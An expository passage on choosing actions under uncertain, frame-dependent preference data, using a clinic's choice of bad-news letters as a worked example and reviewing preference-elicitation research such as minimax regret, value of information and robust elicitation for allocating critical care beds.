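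Equal weights are just as easy to manipulate. Bernheim and Rangel warn against counting frames, because anyone can create more versions of the same one. Adding three paraphrases of the bad-news wording would reduce the weight on the honesty wording from one half to one fifth, although the clinic would have learned nothing. A clinic using expected value could group the paraphrases under a single weight, or give a bizarre wording almost no weight. Maximin is unaffected by paraphrases that get the same answers, but it gives full weight to the most extreme wording the clinic includes.

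### Which frames to exclude

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to remove choice situations from $G$, but ask for a reason other than disliking the result. They think the best reason is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left and step in front of a car coming from the right. They don't realise what their choice involves, so nobody would conclude that they want to be hit.

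The clinic can look for such failures by asking patients to explain the options in their own words. Suppose a third of those who saw the bad-news wording thought "all at once" meant a hurried conversation with no chance to ask questions, and only 11 per cent of them chose candour, compared with 62 per cent of those who understood the question. If the clinic removes the misinformed answers, candour has more than 60 per cent support under both wordings, and all three rules select the blunt letter. But the patients who understood may want different things from the others, so it would be safer to rewrite the question and ask a new random sample than to drop the confused patients' answers.

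Missing information is a similar reason for exclusion. McDonald and colleagues note a long-running dispute over whether supposedly equivalent descriptions convey the same information. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the programme look better than one under which "400 people will die". The honesty wording may likewise suggest that lying is the only alternative to candour. If patients believe this, the two questions describe different options, and the clinic should state what the gentle letter would leave out. Any gap that remains when both wordings give the same facts is better evidence of a framing effect.

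Considered judgement is a more contentious reason for exclusion. The clinic could show patients both wordings, let them discuss the arguments, and ask which answer they stand by. Bernheim and Rangel object that choosing between the two answers is another choice, made in its own frame. Anyone who gives that choice priority has to explain why, and appealing to a still higher choice starts a regress. Goldin and Reck add that, in practice, the order in which people see the frames may affect what they choose.

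Even so, the discussion may leave patients better informed, and that would be a good reason to prefer their later answers. The clinic could check by testing what patients know before and after the discussion. If they learned nothing relevant, their later answers are not authoritative merely because they came later or after more thought.

Timing raises the same difficulty. A healthy patient may ask for candour and then want gentleness while waiting for a test result. One could argue that she judges more clearly when calm, or that she understands her needs only when the result is near. Bernheim and Rangel discuss similar conflicts between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment, and conclude that choices alone can't resolve them. If the staff have no evidence that patients misunderstand their situation at either time, they have no basis for excluding either answer.

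An unusual frame is also not enough reason to discount the choices people make under it. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a rare way of presenting information may be the only one that people understand. For example, the choices patients make after a clear explanation that few clinics use could be a better guide to their values than the choices they make after a standard form that most of them misread.

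Excluding a wording can matter more than the choice of rule. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret all select the blunt letter if the clinic has good reason to keep only the honesty wording and has no other doubts about its estimate. If it keeps only the bad-news wording instead, all three select the tactful letter.

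## A procedure for making the choice

One set of labels usually contains noise, shared bias and framing effects together, and each needs different treatment. The clinic can deal with them in this order:

1. Define $w$ and the scores. Decide whose values the estimate represents, how to combine those people's scores, and what a score of zero means.
2. Sort the errors. Use repeated questions, references, alternative wordings and group comparisons to find out which errors the labels contain and roughly how large they are.
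3. Put probabilities on the errors that a model can describe and new labels can check. Noise usually qualifies.
4. Put a range around the other errors, with a reason for each limit.
5. Work out which option expected value selects, which one maximin selects, and the break-even radius. Expected value also needs a provisional average for the errors in step 4.
6. If the two rules agree, act.
7. If they disagree, remove one error at a time from the calculation to find out which one separates them.
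8. Ask whether another question, a reversible trial or letting people choose for themselves would cost less than a wrong choice.
9. Record the decision, the limits from step 4 and the price of robustness.

The clinic should finish the first four steps before it calculates which letter they favour. Otherwise the staff may adjust a limit until they get the letter they wanted.

### One case from start to finish

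Suppose the clinic has rewritten its honesty and bad-news questions so that both give patients the same facts. It will send letters to 4,000 patients next year, and for now it plans to send them all the same version. It defines $w$ as the share of these patients who want candour, and compares versions by the average rating from 0 to 10 that patients would give them.

The clinic randomly assigns 200 patients to each wording. Candour gets 78 per cent support under the honesty wording and 62 per cent under the bad-news wording. The 16-point gap is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Comparing earlier answers with how patients later rated their letters suggests that raters overstate the demand for candour by 0 to 5 points.

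The staff can model the noise with the binomial distribution. They have no good evidence on which wording is closer to the truth, or on where the bias lies between its limits, so they use a range for each.

For expected value, the clinic provisionally gives the wordings equal weight and assumes half the maximum bias:

$$\frac{0.78 + 0.62}{2} - 0.025 = 0.675$$

The blunt letter then scores 6.75, the tactful letter 6 and the gentle letter 3.25, so expected value selects the blunt letter. For maximin, the clinic takes the lower wording, the full bias and the bottom of the 95 per cent range for noise:

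$$0.62 - 0.05 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \;=\; 0.62 - 0.05 - 0.067 \;=\; 0.503$$

The blunt letter scores only 5.03 there, so maximin selects the tactful letter. This calculation assumes that all three errors are at their worst at the same time. If the clinic averages over the noise and takes the worst case only for the wording and the bias, the lowest share is 0.57 and maximin still selects the tactful letter.

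The break-even radius is 0.075, the distance from 0.675 down to 0.6. The clinic's range extends 0.172 below the estimate, more than twice as far. The wording accounts for 0.080 of the 0.172, the noise for 0.067 and the bias for 0.025. The table shows what happens when the clinic removes each doubt.

| Change to the calculation | Expected share | Expected value selects | Lowest share | Maximin selects |
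|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.675 | Blunt | 0.503 | Tactful |
| Unlimited labels, same percentages | 0.675 | Blunt | 0.570 | Tactful |
| No bias | 0.700 | Blunt | 0.553 | Tactful |
| No bias, and about 2,260 labels on the bad-news wording | 0.700 | Blunt | 0.600 | Blunt, just |
| Honesty wording only | 0.755 | Blunt | 0.673 | Blunt |
| Bad-news wording only | 0.595 | Tactful | 0.503 | Tactful |

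More labels alone can't end the disagreement, because even an unlimited number would leave the lowest share at 0.57. Ruling out the bias would end it only if the clinic also collected more than ten times as many labels on the bad-news wording. If the clinic could only show that the bias is at most 1 point, it would need about 9,000 labels.

The two rules give different results because the wording is unsettled. If the clinic settles on either wording, both rules lead to the same letter, but which letter depends on the wording, so the clinic still needs a good reason to exclude one of the wordings.

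A wrong choice could lose thousands of points. If the true share is 0.675 and the clinic sends the tactful letter, it gives up 0.75 points per patient, or 3,000 points over 4,000 letters. This loss, called the price of robustness, is as large as if 300 patients got a letter they rate 0 instead of one they rate 10. If the true share is 0.503 and the clinic sends the blunt letter, it loses nearly 3,900 points.

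A trial would risk a much smaller loss. The clinic could send the blunt letter to 150 randomly chosen patients and ask them to rate it. Ratings avoid the choice between the two wordings, though the rating question needs careful wording too. If 67.5 per cent of the 150 rate the letter highly, the bottom of the 95 per cent range is 0.60, just high enough to justify choosing the blunt letter. Even if the true share is 0.503, the trial loses only about 150 points. The clinic can reverse its policy after a month, although it can't take back the letters already sent.

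Asking each patient which letter she wants may be better still. Under Goldin and Reck's conditions, 62 per cent of patients choose candour under both wordings and 22 per cent choose softness under both. Even if up to 5 per cent of patients choose candour by mistake, at least 79 per cent still get the letter they want. The average score is then at least 7.9, compared with an expected 6.75 for the blunt letter, so the clinic should ask unless the burden of phoning a patient outweighs a gain of about one point.

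### Choosing the next question

The clinic could also interview patients about the wordings, measure the bias or collect more labels, and must decide which to do first. Research on *preference elicitation*, the design of questions that reveal what somebody wants, offers two main ways to rank questions. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, look for the question that most reduces minimax regret, the lowest worst-case shortfall among the options. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, look for the question with the highest expected value of information, the average improvement its answer would bring to the decision.

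Both papers use questions called standard gambles. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that leaves her with a stable but limiting condition and an operation with a 60 per cent chance of full recovery and a 40 per cent chance of death. Her utility is 1 for recovery, 0 for death and an unknown $u$ for the stable condition, so the treatment is better for her if $u$ is above 0.6. The doctor can ask whether she would prefer the stable condition to a gamble with a chance $l$ of recovery and $1-l$ of death. "Yes" means that $u$ is above $l$, and "no" means that it isn't.

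Before she answers, recommending the operation could fall short by 0.4 (if $u$ is 1) and recommending the treatment by 0.6 (if $u$ is 0). Minimax regret is therefore 0.4. If the doctor asks with $l = 0.5$, a "no" reduces the regret to zero, but after a "yes" the treatment could still fall short by 0.1. With $l = 0.6$, either answer reduces the regret to zero.

Wang and Boutilier prove that, as $l$ rises, the regret left after a "no" never falls and the regret left after a "yes" never rises. The question that leaves the least regret after its less helpful answer is therefore the one at the value of $l$ where the two lines cross. Finding it takes time proportional to the number of outcomes times the square of the number of options.

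Chajewska and colleagues need a prior for $u$. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, there is a 40 per cent chance that the patient answers "yes" at $l = 0.6$, and the treatment is then worth 0.8 on average. Her expected utility rises from 0.6 to

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

Asking at $l = 0.5$ would raise it only to 0.675. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question is always at a point where two courses of action are equally good. In this example, both methods lead to the same question.

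The two approaches differ when the doctor has good records of other patients' values. Suppose only 1 patient in 100 has a $u$ above 0.6, and those patients average 0.7. The expected gain from asking the question is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, so a doctor following Chajewska and colleagues would probably recommend the operation without asking. Minimax regret is still 0.4, so a doctor following Wang and Boutilier would ask. If the records describe people like this patient, the extra question is wasted on 99 patients in 100. If they don't, skipping it could leave her much worse off.

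Chajewska and colleagues developed their method for prenatal testing. Such records can exist in this field because medical centres collect patients' utilities to evaluate new treatments. The available tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each outcome, yet clinics often recommended testing to everyone over 35. After the researchers removed impossible and very unlikely outcomes, more than 70 remained, too many to ask each woman about. Their program asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution, and repeats until the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a set threshold.

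The basic forms of both methods treat each answer as a firm limit on $u$, so they are vulnerable to slips. In the example, a slip at $l = 0.6$ is most likely when $u$ is close to 0.6, and the wrong recommendation then does the patient little harm. The false limit could do more harm if the doctor also uses the patient's answers for other decisions.

Wang and Boutilier found that judging each question by its less helpful answer can make the method stall, because sometimes every question has an answer that would leave the regret unchanged, even if the opposite answer could have helped. So they also tested a version that weights the two answers by their probabilities, and it did considerably better than the others. A doctor can therefore use minimax regret to choose the treatment and probabilities to choose the questions.

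The clinic's options show both the stalling and the difference between the two rankings. The table assumes that the interviews would show which wording is right, and that each is equally likely to be.

| Possible inquiry | Fall in minimax regret after the least helpful answer | Expected value of information (points per patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews to find the right wording | 0.10 | 0.025 |
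| Exact measurement of the bias | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited labels on both wordings | 0 | Under 0.001 |

Minimax regret starts at 0.97, which is the blunt letter's shortfall if the share is 0.503. Measuring the bias or collecting more labels might not lower it, because the bias could really be 5 points and the labels could confirm the bottom of the current range. Both also have little expected value, because with equal weights on the wordings the expected share would almost certainly stay above 0.6. The interviews rank first on both regret and expected value.

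The interviews are worth about 0.025 points per patient, or 100 points over 4,000 letters. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* gives the test for whether to hold them: a decision-maker can safely ignore information if obtaining it takes more than the improvement in the decision is worth. But the 0.025 figure leaves out the value of resolving the other doubts after the interviews. If the interviews favour the bad-news wording, the expected share becomes 0.595, close enough to the threshold that the bias and the noise could affect the choice. Resolving all three doubts would be worth about 0.09 points per patient, more than three times the sum of their separate values. Both papers rank questions one at a time because looking several questions ahead takes too much computation, and acknowledge that this method can miss useful combinations.

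### A field test with scarce hospital beds

A decision-maker who plans to use maximin can choose questions to suit that rule. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, developed a method for officials who allocate things like housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. Each policy has a list of features, such as how many people return to homelessness and how outcomes differ by race, and an official's utility is a weighted sum of them. The computer keeps a set of possible weights and solves

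$$\max_{\text{question}} \; \min_{\text{answer}} \; \max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{\text{weights}} \; \text{utility}$$

It asks the question that guarantees the official the highest utility if the answer turns out to be the least helpful one. The set also allows for inconsistent answers, up to a total error that grows with the square root of the number of questions.

Vayanos and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose true utilities they knew. The table shows the recommended option's rank by true utility after ten questions, averaged over several datasets. The ellipsoidal method is an earlier one based on Bayesian updating.

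| Way of choosing questions | Average rank | Rank for the worst-served person |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 4.3 | 13.9 |
| Ellipsoidal | 4.0 | 19.4 |
| Random | 7.1 | 25.4 |

The worst result for any one person was much better with the robust questions, though the ellipsoidal method was slightly better on average. With most shorter series of questions, the robust method was also better on average. Its guaranteed utility was much higher, but its questions are designed to raise that number.

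The questions should suit the rule used for the final decision. When Vayanos and colleagues chose questions to reduce minimax regret instead, worst-case regret fell from 0.58 to 0.53 on their scale, but guaranteed utility also fell, from 0.84 to 0.75.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, then used the method to ask real people a moral question: which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds when there are too few? They generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time, and simulated the effects of each using British data from April to July 2020. Participants compared policies by life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

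The researchers recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts and careless answers. Everyone answered ten robust questions and ten random ones, in an order that varied between participants, with three unrelated puzzles in between to reduce carry-over. The computer worked out one recommended policy from each set of ten answers. Finally, each participant compared the two recommendations without knowing which was which.

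About a fifth of the participants were indifferent, in some cases because the two recommendations were the same policy. Among the other 155 people, 94 preferred the policy from the robust questions and 61 preferred the alternative. Choosing at random would rarely produce a gap that large (p < 0.01). Johnston and colleagues describe the result as a 21 per cent improvement, which is the gap of 33 people as a share of the 155. The figure doesn't measure how much utility anyone gained from the robust policies.

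The study provides good evidence that carefully chosen questions are better than random ones. It doesn't test maximin against expected value, because the computer applied maximin to both sets of answers. A direct test could apply each rule to the same answers and ask people which recommendation they prefer.

The final comparison is also a single answer from the same person, so any bias in her first 20 answers could affect it too. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average for the whole questionnaire, or less than 20 seconds per comparison, although each policy had 14 figures to read. Only about half said they worked in healthcare. Johnston and colleagues could not check their assumption about the size of people's errors, so they chose a larger value than the earlier paper and accepted that the recommendations might be too cautious.

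### Signs of a bad choice

Staff can tune the radius to get the answer they want. Suppose the clinic treats equal weights on its two wordings as fixed and takes the worst case only for bias and noise. If the limit on bias is 5 points, the lowest share is 0.606 and maximin selects the blunt letter. If the limit is 6 points, the lowest share is 0.596 and maximin selects the tactful one. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 after seeing the first result should arouse suspicion. Writing the limits down in advance makes tuning harder, and publishing the break-even radius lets other people apply their own limits.

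It is also suspicious if a safe default, such as the tactful letter, wins whatever the labels are. To check for this, the clinic can work out before the survey which results would make it send a different letter. With 200 labels per wording and a bias of up to 5 points, maximin selects the blunt letter if at least 143 patients choose candour under each wording. That result is plausible, so the survey could change the decision. If the staff allowed for a bias of 40 points, even unanimous support for candour would not give the blunt letter an advantage, so there would be no reason to run the survey. Delage and Li argue that a set should reflect exactly what is known about a person's preferences, "neither more nor less", and they expect most people to find a set with no such information too conservative.

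Expected value can fail just as badly if nobody checks the posterior against what happens. The clinic predicts an average rating of 6.75 for the blunt letter and can compare that with the ratings it receives. An average of 4 or 9 would be well outside what its probabilities allow. The clinic should look for errors in both directions, because a letter that does better than expected also shows that the estimate was wrong. Hudson and colleagues found in their simulation of ride-sharing drivers that some models' predictions were often far from the actual costs but rarely too optimistic. Someone who checked only for worse results than predicted would have missed most of those errors.

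An average can also hide an irreversible loss. Suppose the blunt letter would lead 1 patient in 1,000 to abandon a treatment that would have saved her life, and the clinic counts each such death as a loss of 100 points. That lowers the letter's expected score by only 0.1, from 6.75 to 6.65, so the clinic still sends it, and four patients die over a year. The clinic's version of maximin would not prevent these deaths either, because it uses the worst-case share of patients who want candour but still averages over the patients.

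*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a different order of calculation for AI systems that act on uncertain values. The system first rules out any policy whose chance of an unacceptable outcome or average loss in the worst cases is above a limit that the responsible institution has set. It then compares expected utility only among the remaining policies, and it can refer the decision to people when the risks exceed the limits. A limit of 1 death in 10,000 patients would rule out the blunt letter at the clinic. The method still needs an estimate of how likely the rare harm is, which 400 survey answers about candour don't provide. The clinic would have to follow up patients after they receive their letters, and until then it has good reason to let doctors decide who should get the blunt one.
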